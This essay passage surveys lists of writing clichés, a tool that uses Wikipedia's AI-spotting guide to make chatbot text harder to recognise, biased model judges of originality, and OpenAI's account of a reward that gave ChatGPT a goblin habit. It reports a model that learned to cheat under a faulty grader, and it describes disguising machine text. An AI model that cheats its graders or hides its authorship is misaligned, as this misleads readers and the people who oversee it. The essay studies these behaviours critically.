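A developer could add these findings to the list and forbid narrators to explain the theme. A model would probably comply, and a judge could check the item fairly easily, but such rules would also penalise many of the human authors. More than half of the human narrators explain the theme, and more than half of the human stories have no subplots. The machines differ in how often they do these things across thousands of stories, which a rubric that marks one story at a time can't measure.

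## Published lists of clichés and what happens once they are known

The Antislop software compiles its lists by comparing word counts and applies them only to a language model. Long before Antislop, editors wrote lists of clichés for human authors. People can read such a list, argue with it and look for ways around it.

The best-known English rule against clichés is the first of six in George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language" (1946). It forbids any metaphor, simile or other figure of speech "which you are used to seeing in print". Although the rule is a prohibition, it works as a comparative criterion, because writers have to judge each phrase against what they have been reading. Orwell gives examples of worn-out phrases elsewhere in the essay, such as "Achilles' heel" and "swan song", but the rule doesn't depend on them, so it also covers figures of speech that become popular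 later. Its weakness is that a fourteen-year-old who has met "swan song" only once can use it without breaking the rule.

Orwell's last rule is to break any of the others "sooner than say anything outright barbarous", but a yes-or-no item in a rubric has no such exception. People also still use "explore every avenue" and "leave no stone unturned", eighty years after Orwell credited the jeers of a few journalists with killing both phrases.

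### Stories an editor has seen too often

Strange Horizons, an online magazine of speculative fiction, published a list of the plots its editors had received too often. The last version, from March 2012, has 51 numbered types, many with variants. They include stories about a writer with writer's block and stories that turn out to be a dream. The list also has ten variants of the surprise ending, which English teachers in Western Australia recommend to pupils. The editors say they can predict most of these endings.

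The editors stressed that the items on the list weren't necessarily bad. Some were included because they were common. For example, a series of anthologies had asked for stories about a machine that predicts how people will die, and the magazine then received many of the ones the anthologies rejected. For other items, the editors objected to the content itself, such as the use of fatness as a sign of evil.

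Writers often sent in stories that matched an item on the list, with a cover letter saying they had done something new with it. According to the editors, these stories were almost always very similar to ones they had already seen. The editors knew the usual departures from a cliché, not just the one the writer knew. They also asked writers not to treat the list as a challenge by deliberately including its items, which suggests that some had. We can't tell how many writers abandoned a plot because it was on the list, since they had no reason to mention it.

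The editors kept adding to the list, and asked other websites to link to it rather than copy it, because a copy would go out of date. A later team archived it "as a curio rather than as a prescription". The archived list still includes stories in which Osama bin Laden is punished in the afterlife, but has no entry for lighthouse keepers called Elias.

### From a guide for editors to a disguise

Wikipedia's volunteers maintain a similar list for machine prose, *Signs of AI writing*, which describes habits typical of chatbots, with examples from the site's own articles, drafts and comments. Roth (2026), in *This plugin uses Wikipedia’s AI-spotting guide*, mentions promotional words such as "breathtaking", vague attributions, and remarks to the user such as "I hope this helps!"

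Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing tells editors not to rely solely on detection software or too heavily on their own judgement. Wikipedia's rule for quickly deleting unreviewed machine-written pages uses only the most objective signs, and the guide says the other signs are not enough on their own. An older version warned that even heavy users of chatbots are right only about 90% of the time, so one who tags ten pages has probably falsely accused one editor.

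It could easily be worse than that. Suppose a volunteer checks 1,000 pages, 100 written by machines and 900 by people, and correctly identifies 90% of each kind. The volunteer will tag 90 pages from each group as machine-written, so half of the tags will be wrong.

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, a set of instructions that tells Anthropic's Claude to avoid 24 of the patterns Wikipedia's editors had listed. Edwards (2026), in *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*, quotes Chen as saying that, thanks to the list, "you can just tell your LLM to … not do that". A later version covers 29 patterns, according to Agentpedia, and Nous Research's Hermes Agent installs Humanizer by default. Chen said that the tool would update whenever Wikipedia's guide did, so improvements to the guide would also make AI writing harder to recognize.

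Some of the edits improve the prose. In one example from *This plugin uses Wikipedia's AI-spotting guide*, a place "nestled within the breathtaking region" becomes a town in the Gonder region. In another, "Experts believe it plays a crucial role" becomes a claim sourced to a 2019 survey. But the original sentence doesn't mention a survey, so a model following the example would have to find one or make one up. An invented survey would be a worse fault than the vague wording it replaced, and the article would have lost the sign that might have led an editor to check it.

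Humanizer can also create a style of its own. Agentpedia's guide to the tool is meant to follow the tool's rules, and it explains that any rough sentences are deliberate because "Perfect rhythm is one of the tells". A model can easily produce rough sentences, and readers may come to recognise those too.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

Research papers are the best place to measure what happens to a word once people know it as a sign of machine writing, because there are very many of them and each has a date. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms. The table shows the share of articles that contained each of a selection of these terms.

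| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| meticulous | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| underscores | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| robust | 16.0% | 19.3% | 28.6% | 41.8% |
| enhance | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

"Delve" became notorious in the spring of 2024. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a blog post from 31 March, "Delving into 'delve'". Around the same time, researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT seemed to favour, including "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing".

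Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words month by month in the abstracts of arXiv preprints. "Delve" and "intricate" began to fall in April 2024, almost as soon as people had pointed them out. "Significant", which Geng and Trotta had pointed out that same month, kept rising. They suggest this is because their paper got less attention than those about the other words, and because such an ordinary word doesn't arouse suspicion.

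They conclude that authors were still using chatbots but were removing the embarrassing words. They argue that the fall would have come later if a new model had caused it, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until May. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) disagree in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* They studied papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, where "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" was also on published lists, yet it rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Kosch and colleagues doubt that authors would avoid one word and not the other, and think newer models stopped producing some of the listed words.

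Both explanations may be right. The monthly figures are better evidence about how the fall began, because CHI papers appear only once a year. New models could still account for much of what happened over the next two years. CHI papers became harder to read even as "delve" disappeared. Their score on the Flesch scale, where lower means harder prose, fell from 26.5 in 2024 to 18.6 in 2026. That decline, which no list of words would have detected, began before authors could have used ChatGPT and sped up afterwards.

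### Banning the em dash

The em dash is probably the most famous sign of machine writing, and it kept spreading. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) examined the discussion sections of nearly 70,000 medical preprints. The share containing at least one em dash stayed near 4% until 2023, then reached 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. It was 20.9% in the first four months of 2026, so the rise may have stopped. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that em dashes became more than twice as frequent in American congressional press releases in 2025, including those from offices that had published throughout.

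Models differ in how well they comply with a ban. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked four models for essays under three sets of instructions and counted em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 |
| No headings, lists or bold text | 8.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 |
| Em dashes also forbidden | 3.86 | 0 | 0 | 1.57 |

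GPT-4.1 kept about a third of its dashes when plainly instructed to avoid them. GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, hardly used them even without the instruction, which suggests that developers can train the habit away once they know about it. All four models have since been superseded.

A count of dashes can't show whether the sentences have otherwise changed. TechTarget's opinion piece *Why AI writing can't be great* illustrates this with a made-up sentence about "today's rapidly evolving cheesecake landscape". When told not to use em dashes, the imagined model replaces both with semicolons and changes nothing else.

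### "Not X but Y" and its relatives

Many readers also complain about sentences that deny one thing to assert another. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) compares 4,744 papers on language technology from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. The figures are uses per 1,000 words.

| Construction | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "X rather than Y" | 0.134 | 0.993 |
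| "X, not Y" | 0.049 | 0.201 |
| "not X but Y" | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| "instead of" | 0.165 | 0.105 |

The counts for the two patterns with "not" are rough because the search also matched some unrelated sentences, especially in the older papers. But "not X but Y" rose only modestly, while "rather than" became seven times as common, so a rubric that banned "not X but Y" would miss most of the increase in this kind of contrast.

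Zamaraeva and colleagues also had models write papers from real titles and abstracts, then revise them in response to a critical review. When OpenAI's GPT-6-sol revised the papers based on 2019 abstracts, its use of "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. A judge who counted only "rather than" would have recorded an improvement, although the combined rate rose from 3.21 to 3.61. This wasn't a test of a ban, because nobody had told the model to avoid either form and it seldom swapped one for the other within a sentence.

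Two of the researchers read 1,000 examples of "rather than" without knowing which papers they came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them. One marked 1.6% of the 2019 examples and 11.5% of a broad sample from 2026, and the other marked 0% and 8.3%. Of the 116 examples in the 2026 sample that at least one of them marked, both marked only 13.

If each use has a probability $p$ of annoying a reader, a paper with $k$ uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

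$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The median 2026 paper has six uses. For the first reader, 88.5% of uses are harmless, so the probability that at least one of the six is not harmless is $1 - 0.885^6$, or 52%.

Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the people and models that compare answers for training tend to favour "rather than", which may also explain how the habit developed. The researchers suspect that raters give credit for a careful qualification in a single answer but never have to read the same qualification eight times in one paper.

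### Is the style bad, or only common?

In an exchange on X in July 2026, some people argued that readers tire of machine style because it is common, not because it is bad. On this view, any fixed style would become tiresome if enough people read it every day, so if a developer removed every current habit, readers would eventually tire of the new style too. Others think many of these habits are faults in themselves.

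Strange Horizons gives the first view some support. Its editors say they are tired of plots that hide the meaning of an ominous event, such as "The Procedure", until the last page, partly because several classic stories do this. The em dash also fits this view, since good writers use it freely and few people objected to it before chatbots began using it freely too.

The experiment with "rather than" is harder to reconcile with the idea that overexposure spoils a phrase. By 2026 the two readers had met "rather than" many times, so if overexposure alone had spoiled it, the examples from 2019 should have annoyed them too. They were more often annoyed by contrasts that belittled the rejected alternative and by disclaimers such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a separate set of examples, the first reader disliked 52% of disclaimers and 9% of other uses. Both readers were authors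 of the study and expected newer papers to annoy them, but they couldn't see which papers were new.

Still, one disclaimer of that kind is good scholarly practice. The researchers found none in their samples of 90 uses from 2019, so the two readers may have tired of disclaimers in particular because they had recently read so many. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to show the same sentences to people who have read very little machine prose. *Not X, but When* (2026) usefully examines both how often models use the "not X but Y" construction in Mandarin and whether it suits its context.

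A fixed rule in a rubric against a habit will stay useful if the habit is a fault in itself. If the habit is only overused, the rule should lapse when the habit becomes rare again, but graders using a list that nobody updates will keep enforcing it.

### People who write that way anyway

By then the rule may mostly catch people. Thelwall and Kousha estimate how many uses of a word are due to chatbots by assuming that nothing else has changed since 2021. On the same assumption, if a share $p_0$ of articles contained the word in 2021 and a share $p_t$ contain it now, the fraction of today's articles with the word that would have contained it anyway is

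$$\frac{p_0}{p_t}$$

By this estimate, about 10% of the articles containing "delve" in 2024 would have contained it without chatbots, and about 22% in 2025. At CHI the word was slightly rarer in 2026 than in 2022, so by this reasoning nearly all of its remaining uses there would have occurred without chatbots. The estimate is rough, because some people who used to write "delve" have presumably stopped. Even so, a word becomes weaker evidence of machine writing as models and their users abandon it, though its reputation may last for years. "Underscoring" is far less notorious than "delve", but by the same estimate only about 2% of the 2025 articles containing it would have contained it without chatbots.

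People also pick up these words from one another. Kosch and colleagues cite research that found words typical of chatbots becoming more common in unscripted academic talk on podcasts. They also note that detection software wrongly flags some writing in non-standard varieties of English. Thelwall and Kousha welcome the use of chatbots to polish papers because it lowers a barrier for researchers who are not fluent in English. Those researchers have good reason to use chatbots, so they have much to lose if editors treat a listed word as grounds for suspicion.

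Knowing the list can make a reader overconfident. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist quoted in WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, says that people who know the telltale signs think they are good at spotting machine text, but that studies don't show they are in all conditions.

How much this matters depends on what the list is for. A developer can deduct a point for em dashes when training a model without any real harm to the model, but a student might lose a grade or be accused of cheating if a teacher applied the same rule. One of the eight published essays that Freeburg used for comparison had 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, more than any of the models produced.

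## Language models as judges of originality

Someone has to keep a list of clichés up to date, and even a current list covers only the habits that people have described. A developer can avoid this work by writing "Is it original?" in the rubric and letting a language model decide what that means.

### How EQ-Bench words the question

In EQ-Bench's creative writing test, which rated the stories from DARLING's models, a language model answers almost exactly this question. In the test's third version, a model writes 96 short pieces, three for each of 32 prompts. A judge model scores each piece separately, then uses nine criteria to compare pieces from models of similar standing, according to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide to the test. One criterion is "Interesting and original". Three others cover how well each model avoids clichés; wordiness and "show-offy vocab maxxing"; and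 needless metaphor or "poetic overload".

The guide presents the last two as remedies for biases in the judge, which tends to favour difficult vocabulary and overwrought, confusing prose. It doesn't say whether models had already exploited those biases when the developer added the items.

EQ-Bench said it retired the first version in June 2024 because scores were "bunching at the top", and it replaced the second because that version also stopped separating the best models. The third therefore uses prompts that models handle badly, such as ones that call for humour, romance or an unusual narrator. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, another story test had a panel of judge models give marks out of ten until August 2025, and now compares stories in pairs.

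Negative items, which penalize specific faults, may work better than asking a judge directly about originality. Surge AI describes a comparison in which EQ-Bench's judge preferred one story as more interesting and original, although human judges had unanimously rejected it. The same judge preferred the other story on verbosity and poetic overload. This is a single example from a company with a rival leaderboard, but it suggests that a judge can mark a story down for showy writing and still rate it as more original.

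### Full marks for every machine story

Alessandro Tutone, Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi tested a judge more systematically in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They took 100 stories that Reddit users had written to prompts, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 write 20 stories each to other prompts from the same forum. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model that had written none of the stories. The study hid each story's author from both the judge and the 115 human readers.

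The readers and the judge scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions. Originality was defined as "the statistical rarity of the approach", followed by a question about whether the story avoids clichés compared with other texts on the same topic. This criterion is comparative, but the judge received no other texts. It saw one story and one definition at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, so it couldn't compare the 200 stories with one another either. The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* makes the same criticism of benchmarks generally, arguing that scoring each output in isolation can't penalise a model for repeating itself.

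| Dimension | Readers: human stories | Readers: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers found the human and machine stories about equally original. The judge gave all 100 machine stories full marks for originality, and gave the human stories somewhat lower marks. The readers' marks for the two groups differed significantly on only two dimensions, elaboration and authenticity, and the machine stories scored higher on both.

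Tutone and colleagues call the judge's behaviour self-preference, but Llama was judging other models' work, so "a preference for machine text" describes it better. It may also have been a preference for polish, since Reddit posts aren't professionally edited. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that even a judge that chooses its own answer on questions it got wrong may not be showing self-preference, because it may judge those questions poorly whoever wrote the answer. Controlling for this could remove 89.6% of the error in measurements of self-preference.

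The perfect scores may be partly due to the instructions, which were to give a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect". One startling image is clear evidence of originality, even if the rest of the story is stale. The wording of the criterion also affected the scores. When the criterion was called novelty and defined as whether the core idea was "fresh and new", the same judge gave the machine stories slightly less than full marks.

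### Agreement with readers

The judge's marks for the human stories did vary, and Tutone and colleagues tested whether they ranked the stories as readers did. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree about every pair of stories and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. The correlation between judge and readers was highest for elaboration, at 0.31. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

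The judge's marks were too similar to rank most of the stories. If it gave only 4s and 5s for creativity, an average of 4.90 means that about 10 of the 100 human stories got a 4. The two stories would then have different marks in only about 900 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 18%.

Some of the disagreement must come from the readers, because each story had only 2.2 of them on average. Suppose two readers' marks have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula used earlier for panels, the average of 2.2 readers would have a reliability of 0.49, and even a judge whose marks matched every story's true merit could reach an ordinary correlation of only about 0.70 with that average. Translation is another problem, because most of the readers were native speakers of Italian, and anyone who chose the Italian versions read the human stories in Gemini's translation. These problems could hide a moderate agreement,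 but they wouldn't explain why the judge's marks were so much higher for machine stories.

The judge's creativity scores also seemed to measure something different from readers' scores. Readers who found a story creative tended to find it novel, original and surprising too. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration and did not correlate with its scores for surprise. Automatic scorers of creativity tests similarly seem to give AI answers higher scores because of their detail.

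The judge gave lower marks on all 11 dimensions to stories with higher perplexity, meaning that their wording was less predictable to a language model. The link was moderate for originality and novelty, where one might expect less predictable stories to get higher marks. (The paper identifies the model that measured perplexity both as the judge itself and as a smaller Llama model.) Human stories tend to be less predictable, so part of this link could reflect the judge's preference for machine stories, but Tutone and colleagues saw a similar pattern among the human stories alone. Unpredictable wording can also come from clumsy sentences, which a judge should mark down. Readers, too, slightly preferred predictable wording.

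The Creativity Index, which counts unseen phrases, didn't predict the readers' opinions either. Its rank correlation with their marks was 0.07 for creativity and no more than 0.11 for any other dimension.

### What a model learns from identical scores

In the version of training that Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rewarding Creativity*, the program divides each rollout's distance from the group average by the spread of the scores. If $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, its advantage is

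$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If a judge gives eight stories 5 out of 5, the numerator of every advantage is zero. Programs usually add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all eight advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about originality from that prompt. This happens whether the stories are all brilliant or all about the same subject, such as lighthouse keepers. If the rubric has other items, only those determine which way training pushes the model.

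The rare exception can be worse. Suppose the judge gives seven stories a 5 and one a 4. Subtracting the average of 4.875 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 gives the seven an advantage of 0.38 each and the other −2.65, so a single lost mark becomes a strong push against that story. If the judge took the mark off because the wording was less predictable, training would push the model towards predictable wording, even though the score was meant to reward originality.

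### A judge that counts phrases

Saakyan and colleagues got more useful results from a model judge. They asked GPT-5 to list every novel expression in a passage and give a reason for each, rather than give the passage a mark. They also gave it a few passages that professional writers had already annotated as examples.

They scored the lists with F1, which is high only if the judge finds most of the expressions the writers chose and lists few others. GPT-5 scored 41.3 out of 100 at finding novel expressions, compared with 9.6 for picking phrases at random. It was much weaker at finding expressions that didn't fit the passage, scoring 13.5 against 2.3 for random picks. This weakness matters because the standard definition of creativity requires appropriateness as well as novelty.

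The researchers then divided the number of novel expressions by the length of the passage and tested whether this rate predicted which of two passages people would prefer. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference. The last column expresses this effect as the chance that people prefer the higher-scoring passage, if they would otherwise be equally likely to prefer either one.

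| Measure | Whose preferences | Odds ratio | Chance of being preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's rate of novel expressions | Expert writers | 1.88 | 65% |
| Creativity Index | Expert writers | 1.66 | 62% |
| GPT-5's rate of novel expressions | The public | 1.24 | 55% |

GPT-5 did slightly better than the Creativity Index, but the gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Like the index, GPT-5 may have done well partly by telling human prose from machine prose. In the public comparisons, where both passages came from models, the effect was much weaker and barely distinguishable from chance.

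This judge would also be a risky source of reward, because a model could raise its rate of novel expressions by adding more flourishes. The prompt includes an example from the human writers' instructions, the image of heavier tables, but a model in training could discover that such images earn credit without seeing the example.

### Why the two studies disagree

GPT-5 is a newer and stronger model than Llama 3.3, and Tutone and colleagues acknowledge that leading commercial models often agree with people slightly better. But other strong judges have had only moderate success. In *Rewarding Creativity*, professional screenwriters chose between two continuations of the same story. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their choice 60% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 62%, where guessing would give 50%. *LitBench*, which uses pairs of stories from Reddit, found 73% agreement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best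 of the ready-made judges it tested. A better judge probably explains only some of the difference between the studies.

The form of the question seems at least as important. A judge scoring out of 5 will soon reach the maximum, whereas a count can keep rising. The judge can also inspect a phrase directly, but to decide whether a whole plot is original, it would have to compare it with other plots from memory.

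There is evidence that comparing two stories is easier than marking one. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* calls head-to-head comparison a relatively easier task for judge models, and the test on legal work found the same. But this doesn't explain GPT-5's success here, because GPT-5 never compared the passages. It listed the expressions in each one separately, and the researchers did the subtraction.

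Comparison has its own weaknesses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *UDA* that judges comparing pairs also favour certain outputs, including their own. A comparison must also have a winner, so the more original of two stale lighthouse stories would still earn credit for originality.

The two studies also used different readers. Most of Tutone's were amateurs, who saw little difference between human and machine stories. Saakyan's were professional writers, who were about twice as likely to call a human expression creative as a machine one. But the human writing also came from different sources, Reddit users in Tutone's study and *New Yorker* contributors and graduates of writing programmes in Saakyan's. If judges mainly respond to polish, they might prefer a machine's writing to a Reddit user's, and a trained writer's to a machine's. They would then look biased in the first study and perceptive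 in the second.

Bavaresco (2025) tested 11 models on 20 collections of human judgements and found that the models' reliability varied with the property being judged, the expertise of the human judges, and whether a person or a model had written the text. All three differ between these two studies, and nobody seems to have varied them one at a time for stories. A developer who wants a model to judge originality would therefore have to check it against the kind of reader and the kind of writing the rubric is for.

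### When readers prefer the less original story

A developer could instead train the judge on people's choices, which improves agreement. The trained judges in *LitBench* reached 78%, and the one in *Rewarding Creativity* reached 68.3%. But people don't necessarily prefer the more original story.

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) uses ten winning stories of about 500 words each from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story from the premise alone. In one of the human stories, a drunk man screams a girl's name in a playground while other parents scoop up their children. In GPT-4o's version, a drunk father clutches his dead daughter's stuffed lion and resolves to honour her memory by changing.

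Klinge and colleagues asked 101 people which story in a pair they enjoyed more and which was kitschier. Participants chose GPT-4o's story as more enjoyable in 67% of answers and as kitschier in 59.5%. They follow the philosopher Tomas Kulka, who describes kitsch as work that appeals to stock emotions, takes a conventional form and adds little to what people already associate with its subject. By that description, kitsch is close to the opposite of originality.

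The 59.5% average conceals a disagreement about the word. Each participant had chosen one of four definitions beforehand:

| Definition of kitsch | GPT-4o's story kitschier |
|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 85.1% |
| Easy to take in | 70.6% |
| A niche taste | 42.2% |
| Bad art | 31.8% |

In a pilot without set definitions, the votes split almost evenly, at 50.7%, because people had different ideas of kitsch and their votes cancelled out. People could disagree about "original" in the same way. Amabile's expert panels aren't given definitions, but their judges already share a good deal of knowledge about the field.

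Some people apparently enjoyed the machine stories because they were kitschy. Among those who defined kitsch as easy to take in, the chance of enjoying GPT-4o's story more was 52% when they thought the human story was kitschier and 80% when they thought GPT-4o's was. The study used only ten pairs of stories and one model from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models. But whichever model wrote the stories, a judge trained to predict enjoyment could become more accurate by rewarding familiar, easy-to-read stories.

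Training judges on expert choices avoids some of these problems. *Rewarding Creativity* used more than 4,000 pairs judged by professional screenwriters, plus pairs on which several strong models agreed. A story model trained with the resulting judge beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.1% of human comparisons, lost 25.4%, and tied the rest. A judge can therefore improve a model's stories even if it agrees with experts only two-thirds of the time.

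The judge compares two stories, so the researchers had to turn its choices into individual rewards. They picked one rollout at random as a reference and gave each of the others +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. This makes identical scores less common, but with eight rollouts and a consistent judge, the reference will still be the best or worst of the group a quarter of the time. The other seven will then all get the same reward. Comparing every rollout with every other, as Motwani and colleagues do, avoids this.

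The improvement was in overall quality, and the task left limited room for originality. The model received character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of the key events to come. It had to follow the outline closely, so it could be original only in how it told the story.

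## OpenAI's goblins: how a reward for playful style produced a verbal habit

ChatGPT developed a habit of comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, traces the habit to a reward meant to make the model playful. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects examples that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be "harmless, even charming", but that the habit became hard to miss over several versions of the model.

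### The first signs

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began to check it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Words can still be rare after such increases, and OpenAI did not find the figures especially alarming. No test score had dropped to indicate a fault.

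The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found it was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". ChatGPT let users pick a personality, and each one added a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message. The Nerdy prompt described a "playful and wise AI mentor" who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI published don't mention creatures.

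| | Share of responses | Share of "goblin" mentions | Mentions relative to responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2.5% | 66.7% | 26.7 |
| Everything else | 97.5% | 33.3% | 0.34 |

Dividing one figure in the last column by the other gives

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response.

A person told to be nerdy and playful might also bring up goblins, so the prompt alone could have produced much of the difference. The comparison therefore doesn't yet show that the reward caused the habit.

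### What earned the reward

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to go through answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same problem. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

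That percentage counts datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. But even a small difference can reinforce a habit if the training program divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the scores. When seven of eight rollouts earn 0.80 and the eighth, which mentions a goblin, earns 0.81, the eighth is reinforced exactly as strongly as if it had earned 1.00. Real scores also vary for other reasons, which would weaken the effect of such a small preference, and OpenAI doesn't say which version of training it uses.

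The comparison also can't separate the effect of the goblins from the effect of whatever else was in the same answers. The answers with goblins may also have contained more jokes, and the jokes may have earned the extra reward. The model would then have learned to mention goblins because they appeared alongside the jokes.

A cleaner test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare how often each version mentions goblins. OpenAI reports no such experiment. Its evidence is the clustering, the audit and the way the habit spread during training. Together these make the reward a very plausible cause, but they don't show how much of the rise it explains.

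### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out why goblins also appeared without it, the company tracked both kinds of answer during training. As creature words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the Nerdy rate doubled from 78 per thousand to 156, the ordinary rate would rise from about one per thousand to two. Ordinary responses contained a third of all the goblins despite this low rate, because they were 39 times as numerous.

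OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could carry the habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in its rollouts.
4. Developers reuse rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is shown.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

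No reward for goblins is needed at the fourth step, because a model learning by imitation is trained to reproduce every word of an example, including a "goblin" that is there by accident. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

An independent experiment gives some idea of how much the reuse of answers might matter. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer thousands of ordinary requests and mention a goblin every time. They then trained small models to imitate those answers under one system prompt and tested them under others. The table shows how many answers in these tests mentioned a goblin.

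| System prompt during training | Tested with the same prompt | Tested with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| A persona (average of three) | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| None at first, then a persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit learned under the bland prompt spread widely to other prompts, but one learned under a persona appeared almost only under that persona. One of the personas tested was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and the habit learned under it appeared 61.9 percentage points more often with that prompt than with the others. This seems to count against OpenAI's account, in which the habit spread beyond such a persona.

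The last row suggests how the habit could have spread beyond the Nerdy persona. Once a model had learned about goblins without a system prompt, further training under a persona raised the rate of goblin mentions everywhere. If OpenAI's reused answers put goblins into the examples for ordinary conversation, later rewards under the Nerdy prompt might have had the same effect. Zhao and colleagues think this happens because a model has a default persona that influences all the others, so training that changes the default affects them too.

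However, their goblin models learned by imitation, while ChatGPT's habit began with a reward. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty grader. The model learned to cheat under a prompt describing an expert programmer. Afterwards, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. So a rewarded habit can spread without anyone reusing the model's answers. Nobody seems to have run the experiment closest to OpenAI's case, which would reward playfulness and count mentions of goblins.

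### The repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. If its users then received ordinary responses, goblin mentions should have fallen by about 66%. OpenAI does attribute a drop in GPT-5.4's mentions to retiring the personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words.

These last two fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately.

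For Codex, OpenAI therefore resorted to an instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog the day before the company explained itself. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", and makes an exception when the creature is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, it follows a line telling the model that the tone of its answer "must match your personality". OpenAI was thus asking the model for a personality while forbidding the most conspicuous result of training it to have one.

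The habit remained in the model despite the instruction. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written just before OpenAI's explanation, quotes the model-comparison site Arena. Arena sends GPT-5.5 no such instruction and had seen creature words increase over successive GPT models.

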